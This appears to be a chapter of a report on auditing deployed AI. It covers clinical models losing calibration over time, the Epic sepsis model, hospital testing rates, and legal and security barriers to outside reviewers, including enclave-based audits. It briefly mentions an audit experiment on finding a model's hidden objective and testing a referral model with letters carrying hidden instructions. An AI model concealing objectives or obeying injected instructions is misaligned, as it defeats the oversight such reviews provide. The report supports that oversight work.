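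A hospital can detect the first problem immediately by watching the readings, and may be able to fix it by converting them to the old scale. The second problem doesn't show up in the inputs, so the hospital has to wait for outcomes to detect it.

Doctors can also redefine the outcome that a model predicts. In 2016, international guidelines redefined sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The old definition relied on general signs of inflammation, and the new one requires organ dysfunction. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026), models trained on the old definition perform erratically under the new one. A reviewer should score such a model under both definitions before concluding that it has got worse.

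### Simulated ageing in 128 models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, carried out what they called the first analysis of how AI models age. They collected 32 datasets covering flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the weather in Basel. They combined each dataset with four standard types of model, which gave 128 combinations. They then simulated deployment thousands of times by picking a random date, training a model on the preceding year, and testing it on data from some time later. For a model of age *T*, they calculated

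relative error = (mean squared error at age *T*) / (mean squared error when new).

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled.

Accuracy declined in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually. Others failed abruptly after performing well for a long time. One neural network predicted the weather well for a year before its errors grew rapidly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. In a third group, the typical error remained fairly low while the largest errors grew, so an average would have hidden the problem.

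The 91% is not the share of deployed tools that will fail. The models were not in use, so nobody retrained or repaired them, as an operator might. Of the 32 datasets, 26 came from airports and stocks, and the four from hospitals covered waiting times, not illness. The 128 combinations reuse these 32 datasets, so they are not fully independent. A larger error also isn't necessarily a failure, because a slightly worse forecast of waiting times can still be useful. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues chose datasets without sudden jumps, so their simulations left out shocks such as a pandemic.

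The two weather models had the same data but aged very differently, so a hospital can't judge a model's condition just by watching for changes in its data. This makes the comparison more useful to an operator than the 91% figure.

### How to revalidate a model

To revalidate a model, a reviewer tests it again on recent patients whose outcomes are known. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each surgical patient's risk of infection. The reviewer collects the model's original estimates, since recalculating them from fuller records would use information the model did not have at the time.

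The reviewer first checks ranking accuracy, measured by AUC. Researchers also use AUC to compare methods of detecting model changes, but here it is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who became infected than to one who didn't. The reviewer then checks calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match actual infection rates. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should become infected. The reviewer repeats both checks for subgroups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across the whole group.

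In the invented example below, surgeons have started using a new preventive antibiotic that patients with kidney disease can't take. The reviewer examines 10,000 patients from each period, with the same mix of predicted risks.

| Measure | At first validation | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all patients | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Ranking accuracy, kidney disease | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Ranking accuracy, everyone else | 0.72 | 0.70 |
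| Infections among 4,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5% | 200 (5%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Among 3,000 with a predicted risk of 10% | 300 (10%) | 160 (5.3%) |
| Among 2,000 with a predicted risk of 20% | 400 (20%) | 220 (11%) |
| Among 1,000 with a predicted risk of 40% | 400 (40%) | 250 (25%) |
| All patients (model predicts 1,300 infections) | 1,300 | 730 |
| Kidney disease, 1,000 patients (model predicts 200) | 200 | 240 |
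| Everyone else, 9,000 patients (model predicts 1,100) | 1,100 | 490 |

Patients with a predicted risk of 20% now have an actual risk of 11%, and with 2,000 patients the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who checked only the ranking would miss this change. If the hospital gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, it still monitors 3,000 people, but only 470 of them become infected, compared with 800 before.

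The simplest correction shifts all the predicted risks together and keeps patients in the same order of risk. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes such a correction to a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, made after aneurysms were found in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another. In the infection example, the hospital could halve each patient's predicted odds, so a risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would become 11% (1 to 8). The corrected model would predict 733 infections in total, close to the actual 730, but only 117 among patients with kidney disease, where 240 occurred. Those patients need a separate correction, and the reviewer should test both corrections on new patients.

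Researchers usually summarise calibration by fitting a line. If *q* is the predicted risk and *p* the actual one, they estimate *a* and *b* in

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* explains that an intercept away from 0 with a slope near 1 means that the general level of risk has changed, but the model still weighs the patient's characteristics correctly. This is the case in the example, where *a* is about −0.7. A slope away from 1 means that the weights no longer apply. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of 73%, and a predicted risk of 5% to an actual risk of 11%, so the predictions are too extreme at both ends.

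Fixed alarm thresholds can miss a failure like the one in the table. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review whenever the AUC falls by more than 5%, the slope is off by more than 20%, or the Brier score rises by more than 15%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. In the example, the AUC and slope hold steady, and the Brier score improves from 0.102 to 0.068 because infections are rarer. Their fourth measure, an index of shifts in the data, wouldn't change either, because the patients and predictions look the same. Only their time limit, which calls for retraining every 6 to 12 months, would prompt anyone to look. Comparing the 1,300 predicted infections with the 730 actual ones would reveal the failure.

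### Four unchanged systems, followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. During the 18 to 24 months of the study, nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their alert thresholds. System A estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours, and system B warned of sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and system D used CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions.

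Kopanitsa compared each system's validation results before deployment with its results in the first six months of use and in the period after that. Each cell below gives the three results in that order.

| System | Ranking accuracy | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
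| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D, imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In systems A and B, ranking accuracy fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but calibration had already slipped noticeably. A hospital that monitored only ranking accuracy would have detected the decline much later. System D lost more ranking accuracy than the others but kept a better calibration slope than A or B, so monitoring calibration alone isn't enough either.

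The paper doesn't specify whether the slope and intercept come from one fitted line or from separate calculations, so readers can't convert them into exact risks. When system A predicted an 80% risk, the actual risk was eventually about 65% if both come from one line, and lower if they were calculated separately.

Kopanitsa also looked for what accompanied the decline. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing at prediction time. In three of the four systems, it was also worse when data arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had almost no measurable association with calibration. In systems A and B, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff hadn't completed. The models therefore often had less information about a patient than their designers had assumed.

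Missing inputs would be useful to monitor because a hospital can count them at once, while outcomes take one to three days to arrive for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. But the evidence that missing inputs caused the decline is limited. Two things that both drift over the same two years tend to be correlated, and four systems over 24 months provide at most 96 monthly observations. The study also has a single author and covers one organisation. It is good evidence that an unchanged model can lose calibration within months, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

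### Models that kept their ranking for years

Other follow-ups from 2026 found less decline. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied an unchanged 2015 score to surveys up to 2023. Ranking accuracy was 0.859 in 2015 and remained between 0.852 and 0.860 afterwards, and the calibration slope stayed within 0.013 of 1. The accuracy of the predicted total varied more, with actual suicide attempts at 82.5% of the predicted number in 2017, 92.1% in 2019, 102.1% in 2021 and 90.2% in 2023. The predicted total was furthest off two years after the score was created and closest after six, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to how accurate it still is.

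*Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports a similar pattern. On more recent data, the model had a ranking accuracy of 0.793 and a slope of 0.994, but the actual odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% meant an actual risk of about 25%. A version fitted without London data did worse on new patients in London, where a predicted 20% meant about 28%. The equivalent test in the North East found no shift in the level of risk, though its margin of error was wide.

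Small studies often can't show whether a model has drifted. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model that researchers had fitted to patients from 2008 to 2017 to predict death from infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Among 123 patients from 2018 to 2026, the model predicted that 27.3% would die within 180 days, and 34.7% did. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 18.8 percentage points, so the model may not have drifted.

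The slope stayed close to 1 in all three of these studies but fell well below 1 in Kopanitsa's systems A and B. One possible reason is that researchers prepared the data for the three studies afterwards, while Kopanitsa's systems had to work with whatever information had reached the computer at the time. The endocarditis analysis, for example, used only patients with complete records. If this explains the difference, studies that use data prepared afterwards will underestimate how quickly models decline in daily use.

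A model can also be poorly calibrated when it is new. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a new model that ranked 152 later patients well, with an AUC of 0.88, but had a calibration slope of only 0.58. The interval was short and the patients hadn't changed measurably, so the model may have fitted its original data too closely, making its predictions overconfident from the start. Without a good early test on new patients, a reviewer who finds such a slope years later could mistake an original fault for ageing.

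### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an outside validation measured its ranking accuracy at 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

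This case is better evidence of the problems caused by late outside testing than of drift. Writers sometimes cite it as an example of drift, and Fosset and colleagues state that the model's performance declined substantially over time. The low scores alone don't show a decline, because comparing hospitals can't distinguish a model that has got worse from one that never worked well at the hospital where it scored poorly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests causes that existed from the beginning. For example, the model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

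Epic responded by releasing a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, but hospitals can train the second on their own patients. Epic reported a ranking accuracy of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong and colleagues then tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently.

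| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row applies when each hospital sets its alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases. For the new version, that threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts. Across the four systems, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The subgroup check found no sign that the model's performance depended on a patient's age, sex, race or ethnicity.

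The new version was better at every site. Since all four health systems had tuned it to their own patients, the study can't separate the effect of the new design from the effect of local tuning. The study also began as soon as each site switched over, so it provides little evidence of how well the new version will perform over time.

The replacement has been slow to spread. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Results for the original have varied, so some of these organisations may have tested it and found that it works for them. Any that haven't tested it are relying on a model that several outside studies found to perform poorly at other sites.

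### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once staff act on a model's predictions, outcomes are no longer the independent check that revalidation assumes. In the infection example, 250 of the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 40% became infected. Suppose the surgeons had given the new antibiotic only to patients the model flagged, 750 of these 1,000 had received it, and it halved their risk. Infections would then number 250 × 0.4 + 750 × 0.2 = 250, as in the table. The model would have been right about every patient's risk without the antibiotic, and would appear wrong only because staff had used it well.

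If the hospital "corrected" the 40% to 25%, some of these patients might fall below the threshold for treatment, and more of them would become infected. Fosset and colleagues describe the same danger in retraining, because a model trained on treated patients may associate signs of high risk with low risk.

The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, as the current definition recommends. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a doubtful case into a recorded one and make the alert appear correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and all four sites had already used alerts from the old one. These two facts make a large distortion less likely but don't rule it out.

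Such feedback could also explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's study, since successful treatment would make the predicted risks look too high. But the share of patients with the outcome barely changed in any of the four systems. In system A, for example, it stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Treatment can therefore explain much of the decline only if patients also became sicker.

The cleanest solution is to run a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Wong and colleagues would have liked to do this with both versions, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A reviewer can still ask for records of who received treatment because of an alert, and compare those patients with similar ones who did not. A hospital should run any new model silently for a few months before switching on its alerts, because it may not get another chance to collect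 outcomes that the alerts haven't affected.

### How many hospitals test their models

The main source of figures on local testing is an annual survey of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their patient-record software in 2024. The figures below cover only the hospitals that did so.

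| Type of check | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | Answered "don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | Not asked | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* notes that the survey asks about tests on the hospital's own data. That is the right question after the Epic case. The increase from 2023 is substantial, particularly for bias, but about four in ten of these hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after introducing them.

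The true figures are probably lower. About half of the hospitals responded, and each described its own conduct, usually through its chief information officer. A "yes" answer also doesn't show when the hospital ran the test, whether it checked calibration as well as ranking, or whether anyone acted on the result. These tests are not independent reviews, because the operator is testing a tool it has already chosen. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models, although they may differ most from the places where developers validate the models.

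The task is growing fast. In the newer survey, from 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was to draft notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals can't revalidate these tools by counting infections, because no single later outcome would show whether a draft note was right. The referral system from the earlier sections is easier to check, because each letter eventually leads to a diagnosis. If the system returns only "urgent" or "routine", the hospital can count missed cases but can't test calibration, so it should ask the developer to record the underlying probability with every grade.

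## How security, secrecy and law keep reviewers out

The referral system's developer may refuse to record a probability with every grade or to show a reviewer its change log, and it may have good reasons. The usual barriers each protect something, but they also leave the reviewer with less evidence.

| Barrier | What it protects | Evidence the reviewer loses | What the reviewer can no longer establish |
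|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | The model, against theft | Tests on activations and on fine-tuned copies | Why the model fails; whether hidden abilities remain |
| Trade secrets | The developer's lead over competitors | Training data, system prompts, change log, internal tests | What changed and when; whether the developer published only its good results |
| Privacy law | Patients and users | Real inputs, logs and outcomes | How well the system works for the people it serves |
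| Export controls | National security | Work by some foreign reviewers, or from abroad | Whether a foreign team would reach the same findings |
| Classified networks | State secrets | Almost everything, including ordinary queries | Anything the public could check about the system in use |
| Terms of service | The service, against copying and abuse | Repeated or comparative tests | Whether published scores are right |
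| Laws against unauthorised access | Computers and data, against intruders | Attacks by uninvited testers | Whether few reported flaws means few flaws |

### Weights and trade secrets

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. The risk of theft is the strongest reason to refuse reviewers access, because theft can harm people who have nothing to do with the developer.

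Giving reviewers access to a model's weights adds to the risk that an attacker will reach them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 employees have accounts that can reach the weights, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one account is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18.1%. Adding five reviewers with the same kind of account raises it to 18.5%. If the reviewers use their own laptops instead, and each is ten times as likely to be compromised, it rises to 22.1%. A developer might therefore let reviewers in only if they use its machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which only part of the audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

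The hospital's board loses very little if the weights stay closed, since testing the 95% claim doesn't require them. Trade secrets are a bigger problem, because they can keep the change log closed too. The developer may not want competitors to learn which changes worked, or attackers to learn how its filters operate. But this secrecy can also hide a fault. In the experiment with four audit teams, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective was the one without the training data.

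Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain confidential, but argue that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers hired to try to break into their systems. This is a good argument for giving reviewers access to documents, which they can read in a locked room, but a weaker one for model weights, because a single leaked copy does lasting damage.

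Even when developers let reviewers see their records, they usually set the terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Readers have less reason to trust a favourable report if they don't know whether the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### Patient records and export controls

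Referral letters contain diagnoses, family histories and addresses. A reviewer who can't see the letters or the patients' later diagnoses can only test the system on invented letters, which can't show how well it works for this hospital's patients. Removing names often doesn't protect patients, because a rare disease and a small village can together identify someone. Removing those details as well may hide the differences between clinics that the reviewer wants to examine.

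Privacy law can also remove the baseline. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it, so the hospital should decide before a review which test letters to keep, for how long and on what legal basis. Privacy seldom has to stop a review, because the reviewer can read the letters on the hospital's computers and take away only totals, as long as no total covers only one or two patients.

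Export controls are less likely to affect a hospital, but they can affect reviews of the most capable models. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to some foreign nationals counts as an export, even inside the United States. In January 2025, the US government published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Where such a control applies, a developer may have to choose its reviewers partly by nationality, and a foreign regulator may have to accept findings that its own experts couldn't check.

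### Isolated and classified networks

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had set up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network with no internet connection. Only the US government could use it. The model was static, meaning it could read the agencies' files but didn't learn from them.

Isolation makes one part of a review easier, because the supplier can't replace the model remotely and the version a reviewer tested is more likely to stay in place. But the files, the analysts' questions and the known methods of attack still change. If the developer corrects a fault for its public customers, the isolated copy keeps the fault until someone installs the correction.

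Classification is a much greater obstacle than isolation. Outsiders can't query the system, so they can't use even the least demanding methods for detecting changes. Tests of the public GPT-4 are a poor substitute because the classified system uses different prompts, filters and files. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine the system from inside, but the government decides who receives a clearance and how much of the report the public may read. The public therefore has no independent evidence of how well the system works.

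A network can be isolated without being secret. If the hospital ran a fixed copy of the referral model on its own disconnected servers, it could keep every log and invite any reviewer it chose into the building. It would have more control over the review than it has with a hosted model.

### Terms of service

Most developers of hosted models let anyone with an account send queries, but their terms may limit what customers can do with the answers. For the Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine developers and judged that six developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

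Of the six companies, only Cohere explicitly mentions benchmarking in its terms, which prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. The count of six therefore depends on reading five ambiguous clauses this way. A university that measures error rates isn't obviously building a competing product, but its lawyers may still advise against the study.

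The clauses have a legitimate purpose, since a competitor could train its own model on another model's answers. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and Abraham and Bucknall note that news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that a developer can enforce such a clause simply by closing an account, although OpenAI is a direct competitor and Anthropic might not treat a hospital the same way.

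In this small sample, the developers that publish the most don't give outsiders the most freedom to test. The six with restrictions average about 19 out of 37 points on the scorecard, while the other three (DeepSeek, AI21 and Meta) average about 12, even though allowing benchmarking earns a point. A reviewer needs both published documents and permission to check them.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. If researchers keep quiet because they fear losing their accounts, a short list of published flaws is weak evidence that a model has few flaws.

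### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testers may also break the law. In the United States, the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under this act for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne explains in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). For instance, it may not protect a researcher who tests whether the referral model treats one group of patients worse than another, because that researcher may not be looking for a security flaw.

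Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In October 2024, the Library of Congress refused to exempt research on bias in AI systems. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the Register of Copyrights had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from copyright law wouldn't help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the decision's clarification that these research techniques don't violate section 1201. The refusal therefore matters less than it seems, but companies can still close the accounts of researchers who comply with copyright law.

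The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) noted that many of the wider issues were outside the Office's powers and might be for Congress or other agencies to address. A new round of exemptions is under way. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), people can comment on ten groups of proposals until March 2027, and the exemptions will apply for three years from October 2027.

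Testers face a more serious criminal risk when they check whether a model can produce images of child sexual abuse, because they may have to create an illegal image. In November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described a plan to let authorised technology companies and child-safety charities carry out such tests before a model's release. The UK government argued that developers otherwise can't identify when their safeguards fail. Its proposed clause allowed ministers to create legal defences for authorised testers through regulations, so the clause alone would not protect anyone. According to Tang's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), the bill became law on 29 April 2026. The proposal covers only this kind of test, so it would not help a hospital that wants to study missed referrals.

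Companies can protect researchers without waiting for legislators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour, a standard promise that its customers can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over this research, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, and the promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. The hospital could therefore authorise attacks on its own scanner and prompt, but only the developer could authorise attacks on the model.

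OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside testing, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network, some of whom take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to notify the company before publishing. Advance notice gives the company time to repair a dangerous flaw, but the limit on testing is unsuitable for some studies. For example, researchers may need to test hundreds of letters with hidden instructions to estimate how often they succeed against the referral model, even though one can prove that the model is vulnerable.

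A promise of protection also helps only if researchers know whom to tell. Freedom to Tinker's account of a 2024 workshop illustrates this with the experience of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A flaw in a hosted model can affect every company that builds on it, and it isn't clear whether a researcher should tell only the developer or all of those companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, mentions efforts by the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to promote immunity for researchers who follow authorised disclosure procedures.

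Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking. To qualify, a tester might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The commercial condition suits audits poorly, because it could exclude a professional reviewer whom the hospital pays. Excluding the developer's competitors would address the main worry more directly. Brundage and colleagues would instead protect testers who follow established good practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability, since a tester who carelessly exposes patients' records should still be liable.

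An early draft of a US bill would give official reviewers more access. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has shared a proposal with members of Congress under which evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers. It is one of several competing proposals. Even if Congress passed it, letting registered evaluators inspect developers wouldn't by itself protect unregistered researchers.

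### What the buyer may inspect

These barriers can also restrict the operator. The hospital is responsible for what happens to its patients, but it is also the developer's customer. Under terms like Cohere's, its lawyers would have to consider whether sending 1,600 old letters through the service counts as benchmarking. Buying the model through another company may not help, since Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

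The hospital may have no right to a separate test connection, to records of which version graded which letter, or to notice of changes. Without these, it can't commission a full review of its own system, even if it is willing to pay. It can still compare the grades in its patient records with later diagnoses, which needs no cooperation from the developer. That would give the board a recent miss rate but wouldn't explain why the rate had changed.

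A supplier can't grant rights it doesn't have. If the company that sells the referral system rents its model from a larger developer, the hospital needs both companies to agree to a test of the model. The hospital should get both agreements before it signs the contract, because it will have less power to insist once its clerks depend on the system.

The hospital should also check what the supplier has promised. CyberScoop quotes terms in which Anthropic disclaims any warranty of accuracy or reliability. If the hospital's supplier used similar terms and the 95% figure appeared only in a product description, the hospital might struggle to hold the supplier to that figure. A stronger contract would state the figure and how to measure it, allow an independent reviewer to run the test, and require the supplier to keep logs and announce changes.

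The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank can use these rights itself or appoint someone else to do so. Without such a law, a single hospital has less bargaining power, but public buyers can act together. If 400 hospitals refused to sign without a right to test, a supplier would have to take the demand seriously. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements when they buy the most capable AI systems, with particularly strong ones for health and defence.

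### Reporting a refusal

A reviewer who can't obtain evidence can still report that fact, and International Standard on Auditing 705, which many financial auditors follow, sets out how. If auditors can't obtain enough evidence about part of the accounts, and undetected errors there could have material but not pervasive effects, they give a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are sound except for those possible effects. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, they give no opinion, which is called a disclaimer. They give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

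The hospital's reviewer could use the same categories. If the developer withholds only its change log, the reviewer can report the 93% and add that the cause of the decline is unverified. If the developer blocks the test connection and the hospital has no usable records, the reviewer should give no opinion on whether the system meets the 95% claim. Neither refusal shows that the system is worse than described.

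Brundage and colleagues propose drawing an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, which goes further than the accounting standard. Whether a refusal is evidence of a serious fault depends on how often developers without one also refuse. Suppose the board puts the chance of a serious fault at 20%, and developers with such a fault refuse a particular request 60% of the time. If developers without one refuse 30% of the time, because their lawyers are cautious or the request is risky, a refusal raises the chance of a fault to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. If both groups refuse equally often, a refusal leaves the chance at 20%.

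A reviewer should therefore ask the developer for its reasons and offer a safer way to get the same evidence, such as reading the change log on site. If safe access became so routine that sound developers refused only 5% of the time, the same refusal would raise the chance of a fault to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 75%.

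## Technical ways to inspect a protected system

Reading a change log at the developer's office is the simplest way for a reviewer to use secret evidence without taking it away. Other arrangements work on the same principle, and some also protect the reviewer's test letters from the developer.

### Offices, laptops and divided teams

Besides on-site work, Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers lend reviewers secured laptops that record what they do. They also borrow two ideas from company takeovers, where a buyer may need to see a competitor's secrets before the deal is final. A clean room is a locked office or isolated computer system that holds the sensitive material. A clean team is a group of people who may see the material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. If the hospital's own staff joined the review, for example, those who negotiate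 prices with the developer should not read its change log.

The developer can also divide the review, so that one person reads the training data, another tests the model, and nobody sees everything. This limits what any one reviewer could leak, but it may hide a fault. In the experiment with a hidden objective, team 3 needed both the training data and the model's answers. If different people see the data and the answers, they need at least a way to pass search terms to each other.

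Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list more safeguards, drawn from workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of each session, and contracts that require reviewers to destroy data afterwards. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, so a reviewer who only needs to read activations shouldn't get it. They found no shared international standard for any of this. Google, whose models such reviewers would test, supported the project.

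These safeguards protect the developer better than the reviewer. If the reviewer runs 1,600 test letters on the developer's machines, the developer's staff may be able to read the letters and train the next model on them. A neutral organisation could hold both the model and the letters, as *TRUCE* (2024) describes, but both sides would have to trust it with everything. A secure enclave uses a processor in place of the neutral organisation.

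### An enclave audit, step by step

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it shuts down. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the loaded software by its hash, the same kind of identifier that Replicate uses for model versions. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

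Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work as follows for the referral system:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree to run the test, and on which results may leave the enclave, such as the number of urgent letters caught and the number of false alarms.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
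3. Each side asks the chip for an attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can answer it with an old attestation.
4. If necessary, each side provides a fake version of its material, such as invented letters, so that the other can write code that fits.
5. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the reviewer sends the letters and the scoring code. Everything travels encrypted.
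6. Each side reads and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The code may contain secrets too, which can make reading it awkward. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions can do arithmetic, for instance, but can't send data over a network.

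The results can also leak secrets. A dishonest reviewer could write scoring code that releases a piece of the weights with every score. Limiting the size of the results makes it harder to copy the whole model this way. If a model has 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a reviewer who could take out 10 megabytes per review would need 74,400 reviews to copy it. But a system prompt fits into a few kilobytes, so someone also has to check what the results contain.

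### Who has to trust whom

The developer and the reviewer don't have to trust each other with their secrets. According to Trask and colleagues, they don't have to trust the cloud company that owns the machine either, as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. They still have to trust the manufacturer, because outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest layers of software.

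They also have to know what the hashes refer to. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can compile it and check that the hash matches. Otherwise, the attestation proves only that the enclave is running some fixed program.

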